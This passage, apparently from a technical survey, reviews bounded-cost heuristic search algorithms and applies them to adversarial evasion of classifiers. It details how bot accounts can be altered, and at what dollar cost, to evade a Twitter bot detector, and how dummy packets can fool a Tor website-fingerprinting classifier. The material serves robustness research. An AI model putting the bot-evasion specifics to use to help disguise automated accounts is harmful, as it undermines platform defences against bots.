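| Budget | Potential Search | Optimistic Search, w = 1.5 | Optimistic Search, w = 2 | Optimistic Search, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 c* | 2,048,601 | 881,563 | 1,408,569 | 2,162,069 |
| 1.1 c* | 258,883 | 114,619 | 283,863 | 1,125,460 |
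| 1.3 c* | 42,607 | 108,557 | 28,372 | 275,422 |
| 1.5 c* | 18,394 | 108,557 | 26,227 | 20,199 |
| 1.7 c* | 12,763 | 108,557 | 26,227 | 10,970 |
| 1.9 c* | 10,559 | 108,557 | 26,227 | 10,834 |

Potential Search came first at only three of the ten budgets: 1.4, 1.5 and 1.9 times c*. Some version of a rival won at each of the others, but the winning weight rose from 1.5 to 2 to 3 as the budget grew, and someone who doesn't know c* can't tell which weight to pick. With a poorly chosen weight, Optimistic Search expanded far more nodes than Potential Search, over four times as many with w = 3 at a budget of 1.1 c* and ten times as many with w = 1.5 at 1.9 c*. The counts for a fixed weight stop falling once its first solution is within the budget, because raising the budget further doesn't change the search.

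Stern and colleagues also tested the rival algorithms with w set to the exact ratio of the budget to c*, which requires knowing c*. Even then, at a budget of 1.5 c*, Optimistic Search still needed 108,557 expansions, against 18,394 for Potential Search. Algorithms based on weighted A* usually return a path with a much lower cost than they guarantee, so a weight that matches the budget makes the search too conservative.

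The other test was the key player problem, where the goal is to find the group of k nodes in a network that lies on the largest number of shortest paths between other nodes. The search adds one member at a time and stops when the group's score reaches C, so here C is a minimum. The heuristic adds up the largest individual gains still available. These gains overlap, so the sum is never too low, which makes the heuristic admissible for a maximization problem. The networks had 600 nodes, the groups had 20 members, and the best possible score averaged 326,995.

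Stern and colleagues averaged running times in this test over 25 runs. Potential Search was the fastest at targets from 280,000 to 310,000, but only by 1 to 3 per cent. At 320,000, about 98 per cent of the average best score, it took 1,194 seconds, while depth-first branch and bound took 1,117. Depth-first branch and bound follows one branch to the end before trying the next, and abandons branches that can't beat the best solution found so far. As in the puzzle, Potential Search lost its advantage when the bound was close to the optimum.

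### Lowering the bound after each solution

An attacker with no fixed budget may want any successful attack first, then a lower-cost one if time allows. Stern and colleagues adapted Potential Search to work this way. Their Anytime Potential Search lowers the cost bound C to just below the cost of each solution it finds, then continues searching. When OPEN is empty, the last solution found has the lowest possible cost.

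Van den Berg, Shah and colleagues (2011), who derived the ratio from weighted A*, reached the same algorithm in *ANA\** while trying to improve Anytime Repairing A*. Anytime Repairing A* runs weighted A* with a large weight w and then lowers w in fixed steps. The user has to choose the first weight and the step size, and if the steps are too small, a new weight may leave the search with no node to expand. ANA* has neither parameter. It expands the node with the largest (G − g)/h, where G is the cost of the best solution so far. Until the search finds a solution, G is infinite and nodes are ordered by h alone. The joint 2014 article by Stern and colleagues treats ANA* and Anytime Potential Search as one algorithm.

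With an admissible heuristic, the largest ratio in OPEN also limits how far the current solution can be from the minimum:

G / c* ≤ max (G − g(n)) / h(n)

Until the search finds a cheapest solution, OPEN contains the node n′ from the proof for A*, which lies on a cheapest path and has g(n′) = g*(n′). Since h(n′) ≤ c* − g*(n′), the ratio for n′ is at least (G − g*(n′)) / (c* − g*(n′)). Subtracting the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction above 1 can't make it smaller, so the ratio is at least G/c*.

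Suppose the attacker has already found a $10 attack, P and Q from the earlier example are the only waiting nodes, and h is admissible. The ratios are 8/5 = 1.6 for P and 3/1 = 3 for Q, so by the ANA* bound the $10 attack costs at most three times the minimum. The older bound, G divided by the smallest f in OPEN, gives 10/7, or about 1.43, and is always at least as tight. The ANA* bound is convenient because the search already computes it to choose the next node.

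Van den Berg and colleagues compared ANA* with Anytime Repairing A* on robot arms with 6 and 20 joints, grid maps, and multiple sequence alignment. In most cases ANA* found its first solution sooner, spent less time between improvements, and reached the optimum sooner. On the 15-puzzle, Stern and colleagues found that their version of the algorithm always beat Optimistic Search with the same weight but performed about as well as Anytime Weighted A*. They still had to choose a weight because they used weighted A* to find the first solution.

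### Likely to succeed but slow to finish

The main objection to Potential Search in *Faster Bounded-Cost Search Using Inadmissible Estimates* (Thayer, Stern and colleagues, 2012) is that potential ignores the work needed to reach a goal. Stern and his co-author Felner had helped invent the algorithm. In the paper's example, one node has a potential of 0.90 and is ten steps from a goal, while another has a potential of 0.89 and is one step away. Potential Search expands the first, although expanding the second would almost certainly reach a goal sooner.

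The problem is worst when edges differ in cost, and it remains even if every estimate is exact. Thayer and colleagues illustrate this with a graph that has two routes to the goal, one with seven edges of cost 1 and one with two edges of cost 10. Both fit a budget of 20, and the two-edge route needs only two expansions. But the ratio h/(C − g) is 6/19 = 0.32 at the first node on the seven-edge route and 10/10 = 1.00 at the first node on the two-edge route. Potential Search therefore takes the seven-edge route, and raising the budget does not change this choice.

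Thayer and colleagues' alternative, Bounded-Cost Explicit Estimation Search (BEES), uses three estimates for each node:

- h, the usual admissible estimate of the remaining cost;
- ĥ, a best guess at the same cost, which may be too high;
- d̂, a best guess at the number of steps left.

BEES expands the node with the smallest d̂ among the waiting nodes with g + ĥ ≤ C, which probably lead to a goal within the budget. If there are none, it expands the node with the smallest g + h, as A* would, on the assumption that no solution exists and this must now be proved. A variant, BEEPS, relies less on ĥ. When no node seems to fit the budget, it expands the one with the highest potential, calculated with ĥ. Both discard a node only when g + h > C, so an error in ĥ or d̂ can slow the search but can't rule out a valid solution.

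The number of steps is usually no harder to estimate than the cost. Planning heuristics often solve a simplified version of the problem and add up the costs of the actions in that solution, so counting the actions gives an estimate of the steps. In the puzzles and the robot domain, Thayer and colleagues obtained ĥ by correcting h during the search. With a perfect heuristic, f stays the same along a cheapest path, so they measured how much f rose per step on average and added that amount to h for each estimated remaining step.

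On the ordinary 15-puzzle all this made no difference, because cost equals the number of steps there. The algorithms generated similar numbers of nodes, and Potential Search had the best average time because it had the least to compute. Thayer and colleagues then changed only the costs, so that moving tile number x costs 1/x. With these costs, BEES and BEEPS were more than four orders of magnitude faster than Potential Search for many budgets. Replacing h with ĥ made Potential Search about two orders of magnitude faster. Plain Potential Search did roughly as well as A* with the same pruning, and a greedy search on the estimated number of steps beat both.

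The gains in the other domains with unequal costs were smaller but still large. In one, a robot vacuum cleaner moves on a 200-by-200 grid, and each pile of dirt it collects raises the cost of every later action. With generous budgets, BEES and BEEPS were about a hundred times faster there than Potential Search. On a set of elevator-scheduling problems from the 2011 International Planning Competition, Potential Search solved nothing for most budgets, with either h or ĥ, while BEES and BEEPS solved several. But Potential Search was faster on an air-travel planning problem when budgets were tight. Few of those instances had a solution within the budget, so computing the extra estimates took time and helped little.

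Fickert, Gu and Ruml (2022), in *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search*, describe their earlier Expected Effort Search, which combines the two considerations in a single priority. It divides the estimated number of steps by the estimated probability of staying within C and chooses the node with the smallest result. In the example with potentials of 0.90 and 0.89, this gives 10/0.90 = 11.1 for the distant node and 1/0.89 = 1.1 for the near one.

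### Dynamic Potential Search

The same ratio can serve a searcher who has no budget but will accept a path within a factor w of the minimum. Dynamic Potential Search, which Gilon and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces C with w · F, where F is the smallest f among the waiting nodes. It expands the node with the largest

(w · F − g(n)) / h(n)

If h is admissible, F never exceeds c*, so a goal that costs at most w · F costs at most w · c*. The search also expands only nodes with g + h ≤ w · F, which means a ratio of at least 1. The node with the smallest f has such a ratio, so the node with the largest ratio does too.

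Whenever F rises, all the priorities change. Re-sorting millions of nodes each time would be slow, so Gilon and colleagues group nodes with the same g and h and re-sort only the groups. On the 15-puzzle with w = 1.1, OPEN held up to 1.87 million nodes when F rose, but at most 47 groups.

Gilon and colleagues compared Dynamic Potential Search with weighted A* and Explicit Estimation Search, from which BEES derives. In one test, the algorithms had to sort a stack of 101 pancakes by repeatedly flipping the top part, with every flip costing 1. With w = 1.11 and a limit of five million generated nodes, Dynamic Potential Search solved all 100 instances and Explicit Estimation Search solved 75. On the instances that all three solved, Dynamic Potential Search expanded 912 nodes on average, while the other two each expanded about 27,000.

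Results were mixed on problems with unequal costs. Dynamic Potential Search performed best on a problem about a robot moving containers, with 23,189 expansions at w = 1.5 against 52,805 for Explicit Estimation Search. On the vacuum problem it needed over seven times as many expansions as Explicit Estimation Search at w = 3, and on the puzzle with costs of 1/x it failed almost completely. To explain the pattern, Gilon and colleagues plotted the estimated cost h against the true cost h*. The spread of true costs grew with the estimate in the container problem, as the proportional error model requires, but not in the vacuum problem. This supports the model better than the straight-line fit on the 15-puzzle does, because it concerns the spread as well as the average.

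A follow-up paper, *Dynamic Potential Search on Weighted Graphs* (Gilon, Felner and Stern, 2017), traced the failure on the 1/x puzzle to the heuristic. The Manhattan distance leaves out the extra moves that tiles need when they block each other. Blocking mostly affects the tiles that belong near the empty corner, which have low numbers and therefore the highest costs when costs are 1/x. The heuristic therefore misses the costliest part of the solution. Gilon and colleagues got much better results by calculating the ratio from numbers of steps, while still checking the real cost before accepting a goal. When high-numbered tiles cost more to move, the heuristic was accurate enough that the original version did better at tight limits.

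In the largest comparison, Fickert and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,652 planning instances from 48 domains, with half an hour for each. At w = 1.5, Dynamic Potential Search solved 1,012, weighted A* 995 and Explicit Estimation Search 967. Two new and rather crude methods solved more by alternating between three queues, ordered by f, by g + ĥ, and by a measure of closeness to a goal. One used the estimated number of steps as that measure and solved 1,025 instances, and the other used a version of expected effort and solved 1,052. With potential as the measure, the same approach solved only 982, fewer than Dynamic Potential Search alone, and Fickert and colleagues could not fully explain why.

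Taking turns helps because some of the effort raises F. A search with a factor w can't return any solution until F reaches c*/w, since before then a goal within w · F would cost less than the minimum, c*. An algorithm that always pursues promising nodes may not raise F for a very long time. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (Vu Duc, Le Huu et al., 2026) addresses this with a random choice before each expansion. With probability p the search follows its usual rule, and otherwise it expands the node with the smallest f. The guarantee still holds because the test for accepting a goal stays the same.

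Vu Duc and colleagues developed this scheduler for another algorithm and applied it to Dynamic Potential Search as a secondary test, with p = 0.7 and seven values of w from 1.05 to 2. The share of runs that found a solution rose from 65.4 to 77.7 per cent on the 15-puzzle with three kinds of move cost, but only from 94.0 to 95.8 per cent on the pancake problem. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 50 cities and w = 1.05, the random version solved 40 of 100 instances and the original solved 12. From w = 1.2 upwards both solved every instance, but the random version expanded between 1.3 and 2 times as many nodes. They conclude that the scheduler helps only when a low F is holding the search back. An attacker with a fixed budget never has this problem, because C doesn't depend on F.

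### Conditions for these results

In all these experiments, the search used an informative heuristic in the same units as the edge costs. The researchers could build one because the rules of a puzzle or planning problem are fully known, and simplifying them gives a problem that is quick to solve. Where the heuristic missed high-cost parts of the solution, as on the 1/x puzzle, the ratio lost most of its usefulness.

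The clearest wins also came on problems where every edge cost the same. The marketplace filter doesn't meet this condition, because single changes cost $2, $4 and $5. The obvious remedy is to estimate the number of steps, but the method that learns ĥ during the search needs long paths to learn from. Gilon and colleagues found it strong on the vacuum problem, where solutions averaged over 800 steps, and weaker on the container problem, where they averaged 25. An attack that succeeds after three or four changes would give the method very little data.

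Finally, expanding a node in a puzzle takes little computation. A position in the 15-puzzle has at most four children, and Stern and colleagues left out running times for that puzzle because they followed the same trend as the node counts. An attacker who can set any of fifteen features to any of twenty values generates up to 15 × 19 = 285 children per expansion, and has to run the classifier on each new one to test whether it is a goal. At a hundredth of a second per input, the 18,394 expansions that Potential Search needed at 1.5 c* would take up to about 14.5 hours.

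## A* against a Twitter bot detector

In the planning experiments, researchers derived heuristics by simplifying known rules. A classifier has no such rules, so Kulynych and colleagues used its geometry instead. For some models, a formula gives the distance from any input to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's decision changes. An attacker who could change every feature at once by any amount would have to move the input exactly this far. A real attacker has fewer options and must move it at least as far, so the distance can serve as an admissible heuristic. Kulynych and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 on a detector of automated Twitter accounts and extended the tests in a 2019 revision. The attack is white-box because computing the distance requires the detector's parameters.

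### Turning a distance into a heuristic

Let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point, feasible or not, that the classifier puts in the attacker's desired class. Suppose that each edge costs the distance between its two ends, measured in the same norm. If the cheapest path from x leads to the goal x*, then

r(x) ≤ ‖x − x*‖ ≤ cost of the path

The first inequality holds because r(x) is a minimum over points that include x*, and the second because a path with several steps is never shorter than the straight line between its ends. Setting h(x) = r(x), with h = 0 at the goals, therefore gives an admissible heuristic. Any lower bound on r(x) also works, which helps with models for which r(x) is hard to compute exactly.

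For a linear model the exact distance is easy. Such a model computes a score θ·x + b, where θ holds one weight per feature and b is a constant, and chooses the attacker's desired class when the score is above zero. A change Δ adds θ·Δ to the score. By Hölder's inequality, θ·Δ is at most ‖θ‖\* · ‖Δ‖, where ‖θ‖\* is the dual norm of θ, the most that a change of size 1 can add. Closing the gap therefore takes a change of size

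r(x) = |θ·x + b| / ‖θ‖\*

If edge costs use the L1 norm, ‖θ‖\* is the largest absolute weight, because a change of size 1 has the most effect when it all goes into the feature with that weight. If they use L∞, ‖θ‖\* is the sum of all absolute weights, because every feature can change by the full amount at once. If they use L2, ‖θ‖\* is the L2 norm of the weights, because L2 is its own dual.

This heuristic is also consistent. An edge of cost ω adds at most ‖θ‖\* · ω to the score, so it lowers the estimate by at most ω. A* therefore never has to expand an account twice.

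The *Guide* to trickster, the study's code library, includes a toy detector that shows how much the norm matters. It classifies an account as a bot if the account has posted more tweets than it has received likes. The score is likes minus tweets, so the weights are −1 for tweets and 1 for likes, and a score of zero counts as human here. An account with 15 tweets and 5 likes has a score of −10. If each change raises or lowers one count by 1 and costs 1, the attacker needs ten changes, and uniform-cost search expands all 165 possible accounts within nine changes of the start.

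| Norm | ‖θ‖\* | h at the start | Fewest accounts A* can expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 7.07 | 65 |
| L∞ | 2 | 5 | 82 |

A change to a single count has length 1 in all three norms, so the true cost is always 10. Only the L1 estimate matches it. The L2 and L∞ estimates are lower because the imaginary attacker can delete five tweets and add five likes in one diagonal move, which the graph doesn't allow.

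The version in trickster assigns a cost of 10 to each extra like and 1 to any other change. Its search uses no heuristic and finds that the attacker should delete ten tweets.

### The detector and its graph

The accounts come from *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users*, by Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft. They collected tweets in April 2016, and four annotators labelled the accounts as automated or human. Because the labels mark only automation, the bots include harmless ones such as news feeds. Kulynych and colleagues used 1,289 accounts from the least popular group, which they describe as having under 1,000 followers, but Gilani and colleagues define the group as having between 900 and 1,100.

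The detector is a logistic regression, which converts a linear score s into a confidence q = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of zero corresponds to the usual confidence threshold of 0.5. The detector classified 88 per cent of the 129 test accounts correctly, against a baseline of 65 per cent. The more complex classifier that Gilani and colleagues built also reached 88 per cent on this group. The attack started from the 41 test accounts that the detector classified as bots.

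Without the original tweets, Kulynych and colleagues couldn't calculate how a change would affect three features, so they had to leave those features out. Two of them, tweet frequency and the follower-to-friend ratio, are among the four features that appeared most often in Gilani and colleagues' best feature sets. A detector in real use would probably include both, and an attacker who deleted tweets would also change the tweet frequency.

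That left eleven numeric features and a list of the kinds of app the account uses to post. Each numeric feature has 20 buckets, chosen to hold roughly equal numbers of training accounts. The detector receives one bit per bucket, which is 1 for the bucket the account is in and 0 for the others. Each of the six kinds of app has two bits, one for "used" and one for "not used". A single change moves a numeric feature to a neighbouring bucket, or starts or stops the use of one kind of app. Each change flips one bit from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the L1 distance is 2 and every edge costs 2. The number of changes on a path is therefore half its cost.

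The heuristic loses some information here because it ignores the intermediate steps in the graph. Moving a feature six buckets takes six changes, with a total cost of 12, but the L1 distance between the two ends is only 2 because just two bits differ.

An account has eleven numeric features, each divided into 20 buckets, and six yes-or-no choices, so there are up to 20¹¹ × 2⁶ possible accounts, or about 10¹⁶. Up to 418 of them lie within two changes of a given account, up to 28,701 within four, and about 3.3 million within seven.

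### How many changes evasion took

Bot accounts needed only 2.2 changes on average to pass as human (standard deviation 1.6). Kulynych and colleagues also simulated an attacker who wants a confidence of at least 75 per cent, which took 3.9 changes on average (standard deviation 2.7). For that goal, the numerator of the distance formula becomes 1.10 minus the current score, because a confidence of 0.75 corresponds to a score of ln 3, or about 1.10.

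One account went from a confidence of 0.12 to 0.54 with two changes. It stopped using apps in the "other" category and moved up a bucket in the number of tweets it had liked. Another needed seven changes to get from 0.004 to 0.501. It replaced its "other" apps with mobile and social-media management apps, moved down a bucket each in tweets and links, and moved up a bucket each in replies and age. Most of these changes match differences that Gilani and colleagues had measured in the same group, where the human accounts were older and used mobile apps more, while the bots tweeted more, posted more links, and made more use of automation, marketing and "other" apps.

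Counting every change as one step treats very different efforts as equal. Installing a mobile app takes minutes, while moving an account's age from the bucket that starts at 1,177 days to the one that starts at 1,270 can take three months. The count also depends on the number of buckets. With 100 buckets instead of 20, the same change in a feature takes about five times as many steps.

Some edges in the graph represent changes that nobody could make, such as making an account younger. This does little harm to a robustness estimate, since extra edges can only lower the minimum cost, so an attacker who lacks them cannot find a lower-cost path than the search did. Links between features are a more serious problem. The number of apps an account uses is itself a feature, and it stays the same in all ten published examples, even where two kinds of app replace one. Someone who carried out those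 changes might get a different score from the one the search calculated.

The A* guarantee means that no lower-cost path exists in this graph, with these costs, for this trained detector. It doesn't extend to accounts outside the sample. The average of 2.2 comes from 41 accounts, so sampling error alone means the true average could be between about 1.7 and 2.7. The sample is also weak evidence about how common very robust accounts are, or about bots or detectors after 2016. Kulynych and colleagues report similar behaviour for accounts with more followers.

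### Comparison with the continuous measure

Researchers often report robustness as the distance r(x). Kulynych and colleagues found that the minimal costs from the graph were up to 26 times higher than r(x) for the 50 per cent goal and up to 486 times higher for the 75 per cent goal. They conclude that the continuous measure greatly underestimates robustness when features are discrete.

The direction of this result is certain because the distance is a lower bound on the cost, but the largest ratio is a poor summary. The ratio can be very large for an account that is very easy to disguise, because an account just below the threshold has a distance close to zero but still needs one whole change, which costs 2. A more typical ratio is about two, since the distance averaged 2.18 and 2.2 changes cost 4.4.

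The figure of 486 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. An account that the detector classifies as a bot has a negative score, so it is at least 1.10 short of the 75 per cent goal. Even if the largest weight were 3, the account's distance would be at least 0.37, and 486 times that is a cost of about 178, or 89 changes, whereas the average was 3.9. A much larger weight is also unlikely, because with an average distance of 2.18 the detector's confidence would typically be above 99.8 per cent. Perhaps the comparison used the distance to the 50 per cent line, or included accounts that started just short of 75 per cent.

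### What the heuristic saved

A* expanded up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search for the 50 per cent goal, and between 2 and 31 times fewer for the 75 per cent goal. The reduction was greatest for accounts that needed many changes. Uniform-cost search sometimes ran faster despite expanding more accounts, which Kulynych and colleagues attribute to their Python code. Searches for the 75 per cent goal took up to 100 times as long as those for the 50 per cent goal, as expected given how quickly the number of accounts grows with each change.

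Relaxing the guarantee of minimum cost saved much more time. Weighted A* with w = 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude. With every weight up to 10, all the attacks for the 50 per cent goal still had the minimum cost, although w = 5 guarantees only a cost within five times the minimum. For the 75 per cent goal, a few attacks had costs up to 1.2 times the minimum. In the 2018 version, even w = 1,000 never raised the cost by more than half.

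Hill climbing did as well as weighted A* with w = 10. This variant keeps only the best node at each step and can't go back, so it needs little memory but offers no guarantees. It found only minimum-cost attacks for the 50 per cent goal, and its attacks for the other goal cost at most 1.2 times the minimum.

Much of this success is due to the detector being linear. Each feature value adds the same amount to the score regardless of the other features, so a change that helps now will help just as much later. Always choosing the most useful change can therefore go wrong only within a single feature, where a step to an unhelpful bucket may lead to a very helpful one.

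For the same reason, a defender could find the exact minimum for this detector without searching the graph. Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 spam-filter study used a table that considers one feature at a time, and a similar table works here. For each number of changes k, the table records the highest score reachable with k changes to the features considered so far. With seventeen features, counting each kind of app as one, and up to twenty changes, filling it in takes a few thousand additions. The minimum is the smallest k whose final entry passes the threshold. The bot detector is therefore a good test of whether A* works on a classifier, although the problem can be solved without it. There is a stronger case for graph search when a model's features interact and the simple distance formula no longer applies.

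### Why two of the norms hardly helped

Every change in this graph has the same cost, so Kulynych and colleagues could also run A* with L2 or L∞ edge costs and the matching heuristic. This changes the unit of cost but not which attacks have the lowest cost.

| Norm | Cost of one change | Average h |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 2.18 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 0.52 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.059 |

With L2 and L∞, A* expanded somewhat fewer accounts than uniform-cost search but took just as long, because computing the heuristic took as much time as the smaller search saved. If h is always below the cost of one change, every account k changes from the start has a lower f than any account k + 1 changes away, so A* must finish each level before starting the next, as uniform-cost search does. It can save work only on the last level, where goals come first because their h is zero. The heuristic from the marketplace example,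 the cost of the cheapest next change, would be at least as informative and take almost no time to compute.

The L∞ estimate is so small because it divides by the sum of all the weights, and the detector has up to 232 bits. It allows all the bits to change slightly at once, although the real attacker changes one feature at a time. The L1 estimate averages slightly more than one change, which is enough for A* to go deeper on promising accounts before finishing a level.

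### A baseline and a formula that don't fit

Kulynych and colleagues also ran what they describe as A* with L1 edge costs and a heuristic that returns random numbers between 0 and 2. They report that its attacks cost up to 11 times the minimum, but A* can't have produced that result. Every account that isn't a goal is at least one change from a goal, and a change costs 2, so the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost there. At a goal, where the remaining cost is 0, it overestimates by at most 2. Dechter and Pearl showed that the cost of A*'s solution exceeds the minimum by no more than the heuristic's largest overestimate, so A* would return an attack that costs at most 2 more than the minimum, which is one extra change.

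The study's table of search priorities also defines A*'s priority as the heuristic plus the cost of the latest edge, but A* needs g(n), the cost of the whole path so far. Every edge in this graph costs 2, so the table's formula adds 2 to every estimate and doesn't change their order. A search that followed it would be greedy best-first search, which doesn't guarantee a lowest-cost path.

The main experiments probably used the correct formula. With the L2 and L∞ heuristics, A* worked through the graph level by level, which a search that ignored accumulated cost would not be expected to do. But the formula in the table would explain the random baseline, because ranking accounts by 2 plus a random number puts them in random order.

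### Costs in dollars

Kulynych and colleagues also priced the attack for someone who buys everything from online services. At the time, such services charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and about $0.025 for a like or retweet. This attacker can change only four features, and can only increase them: the number of tweets, the number of replies, the average likes per tweet, and the average retweets per tweet. Moving a feature to a higher bucket costs the difference between its current value and the bucket's lower end, multiplied by the unit price.

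| Goal | Accounts with a possible attack | Lowest minimal cost | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent confidence | 70% | $0.02 | $35.7 | $281.6 |
| 75 per cent confidence | 19% | $3.8 | $57.6 | $218.2 |

Many accounts could not be disguised at any cost. An attacker who can only buy activity can't switch apps, delete tweets or wait for the account to age, and the cheapest attacks in the first experiment relied on such changes. An attack rarely existed if the detector was initially more than about 80 per cent confident that the account was a bot. The two averages cover different accounts, so their difference understates the extra cost of reaching higher confidence. The 19 per cent of accounts that can reach 75 per cent confidence are presumably the easiest to disguise, which would also explain why the highest cost is lower for the harder goal.

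These amounts are lower bounds. The lowest, $0.02, is less than the price of a single like. This is possible because two of the features are averages, which can rise by a fraction, and the formula prices the rise as if it applied to one tweet. On an account with fifty tweets, raising the average by one like takes fifty likes, which cost $1.25, but the formula gives $0.025.

The dollar costs came from uniform-cost search, and Kulynych and colleagues left a heuristic for this graph to later work. For a linear detector there is a simple one. Let ρ be the largest increase in score per dollar that any edge in the graph offers. No path can raise the score faster than that, so

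h(x) = (score needed − current score) / ρ

is admissible, and it is also consistent because no edge can lower it by more than the edge costs. In the toy detector, deleting a tweet adds 1 to the score per unit of cost, while buying a like adds only 0.1. This gives ρ = 1 and h = 10, which is exactly the true cost. With equal edge costs, the same rule gives an estimate at least as high as the L1 distance, because it uses the best change actually in the graph instead of the largest weight. Its weakness is that one very cheap and effective edge makes all the estimates low, even after the attacker has used that edge up. That could easily happen here, since a tweet costs eighty times as much as a like.

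### Detectors that aren't linear

For a non-linear model, Kulynych and colleagues replace the weights with the gradient of the score at x, as if the model were linear around that point:

h(x) ≈ |s(x)| / ‖∇s(x)‖\*

This estimate can be too high. For example, suppose a model has one feature and the score x² − 4, which becomes positive past x = 2. At x = 1 the score is −3 and the gradient is 2, so the formula gives 1.5, although the boundary is only 1 away. The formula uses the gradient at x = 1, but the gradient grows towards the boundary. When the estimate is too high, A* is no longer guaranteed to find a minimum-cost adversarial example.

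They tried the formula on a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, a classifier with a curved decision boundary, which also had 88 per cent accuracy. Every attack that A* found had the true minimum cost, as determined by uniform-cost search. A* again expanded far fewer accounts, but computing the gradient at each one took so long that the search saved no time unless the weight w was above 2. The result is encouraging for this detector, but without a guarantee that A* finds minimum-cost attacks, the only way to know that these were minimal was to run uniform-cost search as well.

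An attacker may not need to search against the non-linear model. Kulynych and colleagues took the lowest-cost attacks on the logistic regression and tested them on four other models trained on the same data. These included two neural networks, A with layers of 2,000 and 500 units and B with layers of 20 and 10, and boosted trees, which are an ensemble of decision trees.

| Model | Accuracy | Success of attacks built for 50% confidence | Success of attacks built for 75% confidence |
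|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network A | 80% | 49% | 84% |
| Neural network B | 83% | 38% | 95% |
| Boosted trees | 87% | 74% | 95% |
| Support vector machine | 88% | 73% | 100% |

They conjecture that the minimum-cost attack often exploits a weakness specific to one model, while an attack that reaches 75 per cent confidence makes the account resemble real human accounts. The rates may be somewhat too high, because these models misclassify 12 to 20 per cent of accounts anyway, so some of the bots may have passed as human before any change. The sample is also unclear, since no whole number of accounts out of 41 gives 38 or 84 per cent.

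Even so, the two kinds of attack differ a lot. An attacker who can't see the detector's parameters could train a logistic regression on similar data and aim for 75 per cent confidence on it. That takes 1.7 more changes per account on average, and the attacker can no longer be sure of making the fewest changes needed to fool the real detector.

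## Greedy search against a website-fingerprinting classifier

In the bot-detector experiment, the attacker knew the model's parameters and could calculate the distance to its decision boundary with a formula. In a second experiment, Kulynych and colleagues attacked a website-fingerprinting classifier using only its output and a greedy search, which has none of A*'s guarantees.

The classifier guesses from encrypted traffic which site a person is visiting, a task called website fingerprinting. Encryption hides the packets' contents, but their number, order, direction and timing remain visible and differ from site to site. Most research concerns Tor, a network that sends traffic through three relays so that no single relay can link a user to the site they are visiting. An observer between the user and the first relay, such as an internet provider, can record the packets and give them to a classifier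 trained on visits to known sites.

Here the adversarial example protects the user, who changes their traffic to cause errors in the observer's classifier. The observer might be a censor who wants to know whether the user is visiting any site on a monitored list, so q(x) is the classifier's confidence that traffic x belongs to an unmonitored site.

### A graph of padded traces

A trace is the sequence of incoming and outgoing packets from one visit. The user can't remove packets without damaging the page. Delaying packets is possible, but Kulynych and colleagues left it out because earlier research had found timing less important to classifiers than volume. The search therefore only adds dummy packets, which the two ends of the connection discard on arrival. Each edge in the graph adds one dummy packet, incoming or outgoing, between two existing packets. Every edge has a cost of 1, so the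 cost of a path is the number of packets added.

A trace of 1,750 packets has 1,749 gaps, so there are 3,498 possible insertions. These produce only 1,750 different traces, because adding an incoming packet anywhere in a run of incoming packets gives the same sequence. Two insertions give about 1.5 million different traces, and three give about 900 million. Every edge makes the trace longer, so no path can return to an earlier trace, and another insertion is always possible.

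The target was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel. Its features, called CUMUL, were the total numbers of incoming and outgoing packets and a running packet count sampled at 100 points along the trace. The data were 18,004 Tor traces, half from 90 sites censored in China, the UK or Saudi Arabia and half from 5,000 other popular sites. The classifier labelled 97.8 per cent of the test traces correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

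### Why the distance heuristic fails

Traces differ in length, so the 100 reading points often fall between two packets, and the classifier estimates a value by interpolating between the counts on either side. As a result, the cost of a change no longer corresponds to the distance it moves the features.

Adding one packet can shift a trace's readings by different amounts, depending on the packet's direction and position. Suppose a trace's four packets go out, in, in, in, and a running count rises by 1 for each incoming packet and falls by 1 for each outgoing one. The count at three evenly spaced points is −0.67, 0.67 and 2. An extra incoming packet after the first packet changes these readings to −0.33, 1.33 and 3, a total shift of 2. An extra outgoing packet before the last one changes them to −0.33, 0.67 and 1, a total shift of 1.33.

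The heuristic for the bot detector was admissible because each edge's cost was the distance between its endpoints. That isn't true here, so the distance to the boundary is no longer a lower bound on the number of packets. Dividing the distance by the largest shift one packet can cause would restore a bound, but a single packet can change all 100 readings, so the bound would probably be too low to help. Setting h = 1 for every non-goal trace is also admissible, but A* would then have to expand the 900 million traces with three extra packets before any with four.

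### Confidence instead of remaining cost

Kulynych and colleagues used the classifier's own output as the heuristic, as several attacks on text classifiers do. Let s(x) be its score for "monitored", which is positive when the classifier puts the trace in the monitored set. Then

h(x) = s(x) if x is not a goal, and −∞ if it is

A lower score means a higher q(x), so the search prefers the trace the classifier is least sure about. The user only has to submit a trace and read the score to compute h.

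The score measures how sure the classifier is now, not how many packets are still needed. A trace with a score of 0.2 may need thirty more packets if adding them barely affects the score in that region, while a trace with a score of 0.8 may need only one well-placed packet. The proofs for A* and weighted A* require that h never exceed the true remaining cost, and nothing ensures that here. The search therefore gives no lower bound on the minimal adversarial cost and no guarantee that its answer is within a known factor of that minimum. Potential Search can use a heuristic in the wrong units if it is roughly proportional to the remaining cost, but Kulynych and colleagues didn't measure whether the score meets this condition.

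They combined the heuristic with hill climbing, which keeps only the best child at each step. The scores below are invented.

| Packets added so far | Current score | Three lowest scores among the children | Score of the child kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.35, 0.41, 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.04, 0.12, 0.30 | −0.04, a goal |

The run succeeds with three packets. But suppose one more packet would have lowered the discarded trace's score from 0.71 to −0.02. Two packets would then have been enough, and hill climbing would miss this solution because it can't return to a discarded trace. This can easily happen with a curved boundary, where two packets together may lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

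A* and Potential Search behave the same on this graph as long as the search keeps a single trace. All children of a trace have the same g, so g + h, g + w · h and h/(C − g) all rank them by h.

### Twelve packets against three thousand

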